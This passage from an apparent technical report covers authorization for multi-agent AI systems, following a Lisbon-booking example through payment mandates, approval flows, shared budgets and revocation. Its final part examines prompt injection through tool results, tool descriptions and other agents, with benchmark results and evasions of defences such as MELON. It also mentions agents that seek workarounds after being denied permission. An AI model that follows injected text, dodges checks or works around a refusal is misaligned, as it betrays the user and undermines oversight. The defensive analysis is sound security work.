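A task can fail if the server refuses any one of its tools, so these errors add up. For three-tool tasks, the researchers report a combined false negative rate of 78%. The method did better on a public dataset whose tasks spell out each step, where 82% of its decisions for three-tool tasks were correct. The researchers used GPT-4o, and newer models might do better. But they drew the unsuitable tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose ones that look plausible. Even a perfect match would establish only that the trip requires a payment tool, and wouldn't limit the payment to 600 euros.

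*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which personal data a user would let an AI assistant share. The researchers asked 205 people what an assistant should share in a range of imagined situations. The system combines a person's earlier answers with those of similar people, and it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 94.4% on the predictions it was most confident about and 66.9% for people without any earlier answers.

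Such predictions could spare users many questions about routine data such as a date of birth. They are a poor way to protect the traveller's mobility condition, because most people with such a condition would probably want the hotel to know, and the system might predict that the traveller would too. An explicit limit should therefore always override a prediction. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* also reports a warning that instructions hidden in a PDF or a tool description could mislead the permission model while it appears to follow the user's preferences.

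### Signed payment mandates

For purchases, companies already have a shared format for a user's limits. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, among them Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. The current specification is AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. It defines two kinds of mandate, which are signed digital documents:

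- A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant.
- A Payment Mandate authorizes the payment for that purchase.

Each mandate has two stages, which AP2's overview describes for the Checkout Mandate. An open mandate contains the user's goals and constraints before anyone has chosen a product. In a closed mandate, either the user or her agent authorizes one final purchase.

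If the traveller is present, she approves the final purchase herself. According to the payments company Eco, the agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, and to the card network if there is one. After they check it, the agent receives a payment credential and passes it to the merchant with the Checkout Mandate. The merchant then checks that the purchase matches the one it offered. Both sides get receipts they can use as evidence in a dispute.

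If she isn't present, she signs open mandates in advance that can name the merchants she allows and the items she would accept. Company B's agent could then show her signed constraints to a hotel she has never dealt with, and the hotel wouldn't have to rely on assistant A's paraphrase.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, can carry these mandates. Under UCP, the merchant signs the terms of the purchase, and the signature on the Checkout Mandate covers the merchant's signature too. A hotel that signed an offer for 240 euros with free cancellation therefore can't later claim that it offered something else.

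It is harder to tell how widely merchants use AP2, because a list of launch partners doesn't show how many merchants support its mandates. According to its home page, AP2 is available as an extension to A2A, and further integrations are in progress. In the August 2026 version of UCP, mandates are optional and apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform support them.

Mandates also leave much of the Lisbon request uncovered. AP2 leaves catalogues and checkout details to the commerce protocol, so a merchant can enforce "refundable" only if its offer states the cancellation terms in a form that software can compare. The airline and the hotel each see only their own sale, so neither can tell whether the whole trip stays under 600 euros. Mandates also don't control what the agent says about the traveller's health while arranging a purchase.

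A user's signature doesn't prove that the constraints match what she meant, so if she signs a wrong limit without noticing, it will pass every later check.

### Can a model be trusted to write the policy?

Most of these methods rely on a language model at some point, and a model can misread the user or follow a planted instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca's guarantees depend on the assumption that its policy writer is safe. It also argues that a manipulated agent could anticipate the policy and combine several permitted actions into a harmful one. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that checking actions one at a time has this weakness. For example, a check that approves each email because it is harmless by itself could let an agent do harm by sending a thousand of them.

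*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to PAUTH, that the task may be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may produce broader permissions than the user intended.

One approach is to set the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents with a system called CapScope. A model predicts which permissions the task needs, and ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into an upper limit for the whole task. The agent reads the project's files and any tool's output only after this limit is set. If it later passes work to other agents, they can receive only permissions within that limit. An injected instruction therefore can't raise the limit, but the limit may have been too broad from the start.

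Sharma and colleagues reply that the model in PAUTH only translates, sees no outside data, and must write in a restricted form that software checks. PAUTH also asks the user about every call that no rule permits. A translation error should therefore almost always lead to an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would help an attacker only if it happened to match the attacker's exact call.

That is convincing for a bank transfer with a fixed amount and recipient, but less so for a limit. If the model misreads "under 600 euros" as a limit on each booking, the rule permits a range of purchases the user meant to rule out, and an agent could easily make one even without an attacker. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent can solve by restating the task for the user to confirm. But they don't trust the agent. If it replaces "the third address in my contacts"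 with the wrong address, the error will get through unless the user notices it.

Isolating the policy writer therefore works well against manipulation but doesn't prevent misunderstanding. The best remedy for misunderstanding is probably to show the user the finished rule instead of the model's explanation, and to keep the rule short enough to read.

### The Lisbon limits as rules

The traveller's four limits might look like this in an invented format:

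```yaml
- words: "The whole trip may cost at most 600 euros."
  rule: flight + hotel + fees <= 600.00 EUR
  checked_by: payment service
  status: CHECKABLE if one service sees every payment

- words: "Read my calendar, but do not change it."
  rule: allow calendar.read, deny everything else
  checked_by: calendar service
  status: CHECKABLE

- words: "Ask me before anyone buys something non-refundable."
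  rule: allow purchase if offer.refundable = true
        or the user has approved this offer
  checked_by: payment service
  status: PARTLY RESISTS, "refundable" needs a definition

- words: "Only the airline may learn of my mobility condition."
  rule: allow sending data labelled "mobility"
        if recipient = airline
  checked_by: assistant A's harness
  status: RESISTS, a message can reveal it without the label
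```

Keeping the traveller's words beside each rule lets her or a later agent notice a bad translation. Assistant A could propose a definition of "refundable", such as the full price back until 48 hours before arrival. She never said this, so assistant A has to ask her or treat every doubtful offer as non-refundable. The second choice is safe but will produce more questions.

The last rule is the weakest. It can stop assistant A from sending the hotel a labelled record, but it can't stop A from requesting "a room without stairs", which discloses nearly the same thing without including the record.

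The aisle seat and the 8:00 departure are not among the limits because they are preferences. If the departure time were a fixed rule, the software would reject the 590-euro package, which leaves at 7:30, without letting her choose.

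## Approvals, withdrawal and shared limits during a task

The rule "ask me before anyone buys something non-refundable" works only if company C's hotel agent can get a question to the traveller, who deals only with assistant A. A2A lets agents pass such a question back to her through the other agents, but it doesn't define what her answer permits. The companies also have no adopted standard for keeping several agents within one budget, or for withdrawing all her permissions at once.

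### A question from three agents away

Suppose company C's agent finds only one suitable room, and it is non-refundable. Under the A2A Project's specification, the question can travel as follows:

1. Company C's agent changes the state of its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs.
2. Company B's agent can't approve the purchase, so it puts its own task for assistant A into the same state.
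3. Assistant A asks the traveller.
4. If she agrees, company C's agent receives a credential that represents her approval, preferably over a direct, secure connection.
5. Company C's agent continues. It doesn't have to wait for another message from company B.

In the first step, company C's reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-931",
    "contextId": "ctx-27",
    "status": {
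      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-58",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          {
            "text": "Hotel Miradouro costs 240 euros and is non-refundable. The traveller must approve the booking."
          }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The explanation is ordinary text, so company B's agent could shorten it to "please confirm the hotel" and lose the word that matters.

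The specification also lets company B contact another person, agent or service instead of passing the question on. One of company B's own employees could therefore approve the purchase, even though only the traveller may lift this limit.

### What her answer covers

A2A's working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, does not define the form of her answer, what it covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it, so the companies, the credential issuer or an A2A extension must do so. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the change of state as permission or assume that a credential for one question also covers later messages in the same task.

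Companies could interpret this differently. If the traveller approves the room at 240 euros but the price has already risen to 255, company C might book it anyway because the trip would still cost less than 600 euros, while another company might ask her again.

Existing software uses different formats for the request. The Rust software kit *a2a-rust 0.1.0* describes it with a web address, a credential type and a list of scopes. MuleSoft, whose product adds access rules to A2A agents, uses its own format and accepts the access token inside an A2A message. Every agent that forwards such a message can read the token. The A2A Project therefore recommends encrypting sensitive credentials and making them usable only by the agent that requested them.

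DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes an extension that answers the request with a signed credential from the user's digital wallet. Assistant A could forward company C's request to the wallet on the traveller's phone, and her response would be valid only for that request. Such credentials mainly prove identity or a qualification, so the request would have to include the purchase for her response to show that she agreed to pay 240 euros. The extension is still experimental, according to a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026).

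### Why a click in the assistant isn't enough

If Assistant A shows the traveller an "Approve" button, the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires the assistant to tie the traveller's confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. A confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization by itself.

The payment service can't observe the traveller's click, so it has to rely on assistant A's report. It can't tell whether an injected instruction misled assistant A or whether assistant A's interface showed a different price. An authorization server can request approval from the traveller directly and issue a token only if she agrees.

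Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a way to do this, known as CIBA. For the hotel payment, it would work like this:

1. Assistant A sends the payment service's authorization server an identifier for the traveller and the scopes it needs.
2. The server returns a request number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
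3. The server contacts the traveller, usually on her phone, where she signs in and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, assistant A receives an access token. The request number then stops working.

The request can include a short message that appears both in assistant A's window and on her phone, so she can check that both refer to the same request. The message is optional and may be only a random code, which wouldn't tell her the price or the cancellation terms. ConnectID (2026) requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of CIBA, which is used for sharing identity data. For purchases, Sweeney proposes combining CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, which can state the amount and payee.

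Someone who knows the traveller's email address might be able to send approval requests to her phone. CIBA therefore lets servers require a secret code that she gives to the client. The client must not store the code, so she has to give it again for every approval.

Commercial software, including PingOne, already supports CIBA, according to Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*. But the traveller needs an account that the authorization server recognizes, and the company that starts the request has to identify her. Assistant A can do that more easily than company C, which may not know who she is. Kasselman and colleagues also note that CIBA doesn't fit well when approval becomes necessary in the middle of a task.

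Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate service holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation, so an agent couldn't use an approval for 240 euros to pay a bill for 255.

### Task-based access control

Task-based access control is meant to limit an agent to what its current task requires. AGNTCY's software does part of this by applying rules to named tools. When a rule requires approval, the software stops the call and sends a notification to a person's device. It checks the rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect before the agent's token expires.

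Despite the name, these rules apply to the agent, not to a particular task. If company C's agent may call `book_room`, it may do so for any customer. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent or service it is calling, and the name of the tool. AGNTCY doesn't list the price among these details, so the traveller might not learn how much she is paying.

AGNTCY proposes a signed permission that names the task, the agent, the action and the resource, and that expires with the task. Part of it might look like this for the hotel:

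```json
{
  "a2a": { "taskId": "task-931" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["book"],
      "locations": ["https://hotels.example"],
      "datatypes": ["offer:miradouro-240-nonrefundable"]
    }
  ]
}
```

AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such permissions yet, nor does it connect its approval notices to A2A's authorization-required state.

### Do people read what they approve?

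People who see many permission requests often stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

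Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making automated review the default for several of its plans. The traveller would see far fewer requests than a programmer does, but fatigue can't be the only cause of the missed commands, because the testers missed most of them even early in a session.

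Unclear approval requests are another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the request was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

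Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate customers. Supervising made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. Stopping is safe but may leave the traveller without a room. Thirteen participants also had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

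People may not know in advance what they will object to. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that users' standards for a correct result are subjective and can change. The traveller might realize that she wants a hotel near the conference centre only when she sees one that is far from it.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines reusable rules that people without a software background write in plain language. Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, proposes asking once for all the scopes a task needs. A single request would suit routine access, such as searching for rooms. But for the non-refundable booking, the user would be giving a general permission to book before anyone knows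 the price, instead of approving a specific room.

The requests that remain should show the consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined effect. For the hotel, the request could be:

```text
Company C's hotel agent needs your approval to book this room:
Hotel Miradouro, Lisbon, 9 to 11 March 2027
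Price: 240 euros, including fees. NO REFUND.
```

Trip total after this booking: 580 of 600 euros.
Your approval covers this booking only and expires in 10 minutes.
```

It should also be clear what the traveller's refusal rules out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for workarounds after someone denies them permission. If she rejects the room, company C's agent should look for a refundable one instead of trying to book the same room through another website.

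### One budget, several agents

Suppose assistant A now gives the flight to one agent and the hotel to another, and each has permission to spend up to 600 euros. Together they can spend 1,200. A shared counter doesn't fully solve this if the agents first read it and then pay:

| Step | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that 600 euros are left | | 0 euros |
| 2 | | Reads that 600 euros are left | 0 euros |
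| 3 | Pays 340 euros | | 340 euros |
| 4 | | Pays 300 euros | 640 euros |

Both agents obeyed the limit as they saw it. To prevent the error, the service that keeps the count has to check the limit and set the money aside in one indivisible step, so that no other request can come in between. If L is the limit, s the amount already spent, r the amount reserved and a the new request, the service accepts only if

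s + r + a ≤ L

and immediately increases r by a. The flight agent first reserves 340 euros. When the hotel agent asks for 300, the sum is 0 + 340 + 300 = 640, so the service refuses. It would accept 240, for a total of 580.

After a successful payment of p euros, the service subtracts a from r and adds p to s. Because p is at most a, s + r can't grow in this step, so it never exceeds L. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system keeps shared budgets, and its guarantee also depends on deciding requests one at a time.

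Assistant A could instead divide the money in advance, with 340 euros for the flight and 260 for the hotel. The agents then need no shared counter, but neither can use money the other leaves unspent. If the flight costs 330 euros and the hotel 265, the hotel purchase fails even though the trip would cost 595 euros, which is within the 600-euro total.

When agents from different companies share a spending limit, the harder problem is deciding who tracks the total. A payment service can do it only if both purchases go through that service. Sweeney's limit on the number of calls doesn't help, because ten permitted calls could cost any amount.

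### Why a retry can buy twice

Company C's agent sends a booking for 240 euros, and the hotel service accepts it. The connection fails before the confirmation arrives. After a while, the agent tries again, and the traveller ends up with two non-refundable rooms.

The usual way to prevent duplicate bookings is to give each purchase a unique number and reuse it on every retry. The hotel service recognizes the number and returns the first result instead of booking again. The harness should create and store the number, because a model might treat the retry as a new purchase and generate a different number.

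Messages about a booking can also arrive twice. Ghumare notes that A2A requires at least one attempt to deliver a notification and allows duplicates, so the receiving software must handle the same notification twice without harm. If assistant A adds 240 euros to the total each time it receives a confirmation, a duplicate will make the trip's budget appear spent.

A unique number doesn't help if company B gives up on company C and sends the task to another hotel agent, whose service has never seen the number. Reserving the money can still prevent a second purchase. The 240 euros for the first booking should stay reserved until it's known whether that booking succeeded. Together with the 340 euros for the flight, this leaves only 20 euros, so the payment service refuses to pay for another room.

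### Changing her mind

If the traveller cancels the trip, the effect depends on how far the agents have got.

The companies can still withdraw an agent's token or approval before the agent sends a request. But a booking may already be waiting in a queue, and Zhou and Zhang warn that such delayed actions can outlast their approval. The service therefore has to check the approval again when it carries out the booking.

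Withdrawing a token may not stop a request that is already on its way. Sweeney requires the delegation server to return an error for any unfinished request that uses a withdrawn token. But if the server has already forwarded the booking to the hotel, the hotel may still complete it. Someone then has to check with the hotel, cancel the room and accept the loss if the booking is non-refundable. A2A also has a command for cancelling a task, but the called agent can reply that it can't cancel, and the command doesn't withdraw any tokens.

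Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already disclosed. If company B has told the hotel about the traveller's mobility condition, the hotel still has that information after she withdraws company B's access. She can ask the hotel to delete its record, but staff may still remember it. The agents' own systems can also keep copies after the agents lose access to the original. Her limit on disclosure therefore has to take effect before an agent sends anything.

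### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to issue tokens that expire soon. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to withdrawing them explicitly. If tokens last 15 minutes, an agent can continue for up to 15 minutes after the server stops renewing them.

The delay before a withdrawal takes effect can grow along a chain of agents. If the servers don't check for a withdrawal at each handoff, an agent could exchange its token just before it expires, and the next agent would get a new token with a full lifetime. With n tokens that each last T minutes, the longest delay approaches n × T, which is 45 minutes for three agents with 15-minute tokens. Asor's rule that no token may outlast its parent limits the delay to 15 minutes.

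Security-event signals can be faster. A company can subscribe to notices from another company, for example through the Shared Signals Framework, to learn that a user's session has ended or her account has become risky. Only subscribers receive these notices. Kasselman and colleagues expect a company that receives one to discard stored tokens or reduce access "without undue delay", but they set no time limit.

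Cascading revocation withdraws a token and every token derived from it. Sweeney requires the server to invalidate the first token within one second and all its descendants within five. These limits are draft requirements, not measured delays, and they depend on Sweeney's central server handling every call. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), another individual draft, proposes a way to pass withdrawals between organizations.

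### Withdrawing one path but not another

Several agents may use the same hotel agent for one traveller. Suppose she has also asked company D to plan a trip to Madrid, and company D uses company C's agent too. If she withdraws company B's authority, company C's agent should stop working on the Lisbon trip but continue with the Madrid one.

VERA, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, represents the agents and their delegations as a graph. The traveller's withdrawal removes one connection, and a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent path from her remains. If G is the graph and e the connection she removes, company C's agent keeps its access if

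there is a path from the traveller to C in G ∖ {e}.

The rule should apply to each permission separately. If company D's path allows only searching, company C must lose the booking permission it received through company B. If she cancelled because company C's agent behaved badly, she has to withdraw every path that leads to that agent.

### What companies can use today

| Part | Available now | Still a proposal |
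|---|---|---|
| Passing a question to the user | A2A 1.0's authorization-required state | A shared definition of what her answer covers; the wallet extension is experimental |
| Approval through an authorization server | CIBA, in products such as PingOne | A better fit for questions in the middle of a task |
| Task-based access control | AGNTCY's rules for named tools | A permission tied to one task |
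| Shared budget | A count kept by one payment service | A common way for several companies to reserve money |
| Withdrawal | Short-lived tokens; signals between companies that subscribe | Cascades across companies, in the drafts by Sweeney and Fane |

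## Prompt injection through tools and other agents

A hotel's web page can lead a booking agent to reveal the traveller's mobility condition if the page contains text that the agent's model follows as an instruction. No one has to steal a token, forge an approval or exceed the budget. Newer models follow such text less often than older ones, but in one late-2026 benchmark the attacks still worked at least occasionally on all 22 models.

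### Instructions and data in one stream

A model processes its whole context window, from the user's request to the latest tool result, as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than the text of a web page. But the model calculates its output from the whole sequence, so the words on a hotel's web page can still influence which tool it selects. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but ordinary language models have no separate input for data.

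A model can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because many are useful. If a hotel page says that guests arriving after 22:00 must phone the front desk, a booking agent should take that into account. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source that may authorize an action. The hotel page can supply the phone number, but it can't authorize anyone to disclose the traveller's health information. To apply this distinction, software must track where each piece of text came from and what its source may authorize.

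Attackers can make their requests look like part of the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack that presented the attacker's request as a security step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's goal doesn't help much against such an attack, because the model may comply in order to reach that goal.

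### Three entry points

Injected text can reach assistant A in a tool result, such as a hotel listing, an email or a review. An attacker can inject text without access to the tool itself. For example, a guest who posts a hotel review can get text into the assistant's context if the tool returns that review.

The second entry point is the tool description, which the tool's provider writes. The harness adds descriptions to the context before the model picks a tool, so a description can affect how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. For example, a weather tool's description could contain an instruction to include the traveller's calendar in every hotel enquiry.

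Reviewing a tool once isn't enough, because the server can return a different description the next time the client asks for its list of tools. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record a hash of each tool definition it loads, so that ordinary code can detect a change. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a system in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition. Both methods can reveal that a description has changed since the user approved it, but neither shows that the first version was harmless. A server can also leave the description unchanged and put a malicious instruction in a tool's result.

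Messages from another company's agent are the third entry point. Company B might be dishonest, or its agent might have read a manipulated hotel page and repeated the request it found there. Unlike a web page, company B's agent can offer a reason and ask again if assistant A declines to send medical details.

| Entry point | Who can write the text | What an earlier approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Anyone who can edit the page, review or email | The call, but not the text that comes back |
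| Tool description | The tool's provider | The version that someone reviewed |
| Message from another agent | The other company, or anyone who has manipulated its agent | Working with that company, but not each of its requests |

An agent can also save injected text to its memory and read it again in a later task.

### Why valid tokens don't help

Suppose company B's agent reports that the hotel needs the guest's medical requirements to confirm the room. Assistant A has information about the guest's mobility condition and emails it to the hotel. The mail service delivers the message because assistant A's token is genuine and covers sending mail.

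Assistant A is now a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It needs permission to read the condition and send mail so it can tell the airline, but the traveller never permitted it to tell the hotel. As Zhou and Zhang note, access to a document doesn't always include authority to transmit it, so a valid permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next.

### Early benchmarks

In InjecAgent, an early test of injection through tools, an agent built on a leading model at the time followed injected instructions in about a quarter of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. AgentDojo, from 2024, tests agents on simulated tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions.

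These benchmarks made the problem measurable, but fixed sets of attacks soon become outdated. Developers can train a model or tune a defence until the known attacks fail, but attacks with new wording may still work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models already scored so high on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could show little further improvement.

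### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest on indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

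In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains text the attacker wrote to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks worked more often on agents with specialized tools (4.8%) than on agents that operate a screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%). The correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks was weak and not statistically significant, and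 the researchers think a developer's training methods matter more.

The contest gave attackers unusual advantages. They saw the conversation, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, many participants were probably not experts, and a more skilled attacker could exceed that bound.

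The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The texts presented the conversation as a simulation, with the attacker's text as its control panel.

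Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also organized a three-week bug bounty that tests production agents, both harness and model.

### Success rates for current models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which instructions arrive through a tool. The Lisbon traveller mainly faces indirect attacks, which models resist less well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives scores for the successor model,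 GPT-6 Sol, that correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

Anthropic says prompt injection is the area of agent safety where Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Digital Applied (2026) reports results for adaptive attacks on the earlier Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent.

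Two tests from outside the model developers gave much worse results. One, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, adapts real attack methods to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. In the other, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares this attack with a test of the same product that Anthropic had commissioned.

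| Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Tries | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | Yes, people saw each response | Repeated; rate is per try | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| OpenAI's indirect tests (TechRepublic, Cross) | The averages don't show this | Rate is per try for GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Sol 2.87% |
| Gray Swan test (The Decoder) | Unclear; Gray Swan's published benchmark replays recorded attacks | 15 | Opus 5 2.0%, Mythos 5 2.6%, Fable 5 2.8% |
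| Coding attacks (Digital Applied) | Yes | 200 per scenario | Fable 5 0.41%, Opus 4.8 2.09% |
| FrontierBreach (PromptArmor) | Apparently not; a pipeline generated the cases | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, GPT-6 Astra 7.6%, Fable 5.2 10.0%, Grok 4.5 91.4% |
| Commissioned test of Claude Code (Heaton) | Apparently not | 10 runs of each of 72 scenarios | 0.00% |
| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code (Heaton) | Yes, he designed it for this product | Small sample | About 60% to 80% |

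These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because a failure rate per attempt isn't comparable to one after 15 attempts. Even the same model's results vary widely between tests. Opus 5 had no failures in the browser scenarios, but its failure rate was 2.0% in Gray Swan's test and 10.0% in PromptArmor's. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when models fail its benchmark, while Anthropic benefits when its own models do well.

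Even if none of 129 independent scenarios leads to a successful attack, the true success rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. The 720 Claude Code runs covered only 72 different scenarios, so the repeats revealed little about attacks outside that set.

Repeated attempts can also make prompt injection more likely to succeed. In February 2026 figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

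### Marking, training and detection against an adaptive attacker

Developers have three main ways to make a model itself more resistant to prompt injection. They can mark which text is trustworthy, train the model on example attacks, or have a separate model look for suspicious text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which used one of these methods. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two mainly protect against users who ask for harmful content.

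The researchers let the attacker respond to each defence. Their automated attacks repeated a simple cycle: propose a text, see how the model reacts, score the result and revise the text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, marking defences had let through as few as 1%, and a trained model called MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Adaptive attacks gave very different results:

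| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Look for suspicious text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Looks for suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
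| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. Attackers who knew how the defence worked got past it by instructing the model to behave normally whenever someone asked for a summary, so the two runs no longer matched.

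Detectors have a different weakness, which is that they can't block some injections without also blocking many real notes. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, for instance by saying that company policy required deleting a file. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

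These rates are a worst case. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. Someone who plants text in a hotel review gets less feedback, but they could practise on their own copy of the agent first if they can identify the product and its defences.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalize, and that earlier work on image recognition succeeded only when training included new attacks. OpenAI later trained its models in a similar way. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, learns by trying to break defending models, which also improve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, this training reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on direct injections to about a sixth. The failure rates of around 3% on indirect injections suggest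 that the method helps but doesn't stop every attack.

GPT-Red also found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In a 2025 test by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than an automated search. Together they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the search broke 69%. The two results can't be compared directly because the 2025 test pooled the efforts of hundreds of people. However, GPT-Red's result suggests that a contest among people can now underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with a model's help.

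Reasoning before acting may protect agents a little. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. This comparison covers only one model, and most others in the contest ran without reasoning.

Neither developer has presented training as a complete solution. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

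### Injection between agents and through MCP servers

The published rates mostly cover injections in tool results. In the contest, the attacker controlled part of one outside source and had a single turn, so the results don't measure how well a model resists repeated requests from another agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats unintended engagement with messages from external agents as a separate safety topic.

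A chain of agents could weaken or strengthen an injection. Each agent rewrites what it passes on, so company B's summary might drop the planted instruction as irrelevant. But the summary might also turn "this web page asks for medical details" into "the hotel requires medical details". Assistant A would then receive what looks like a factual report from a company it works with, and the wording would contain nothing unusual for a detector or a trained model to flag.

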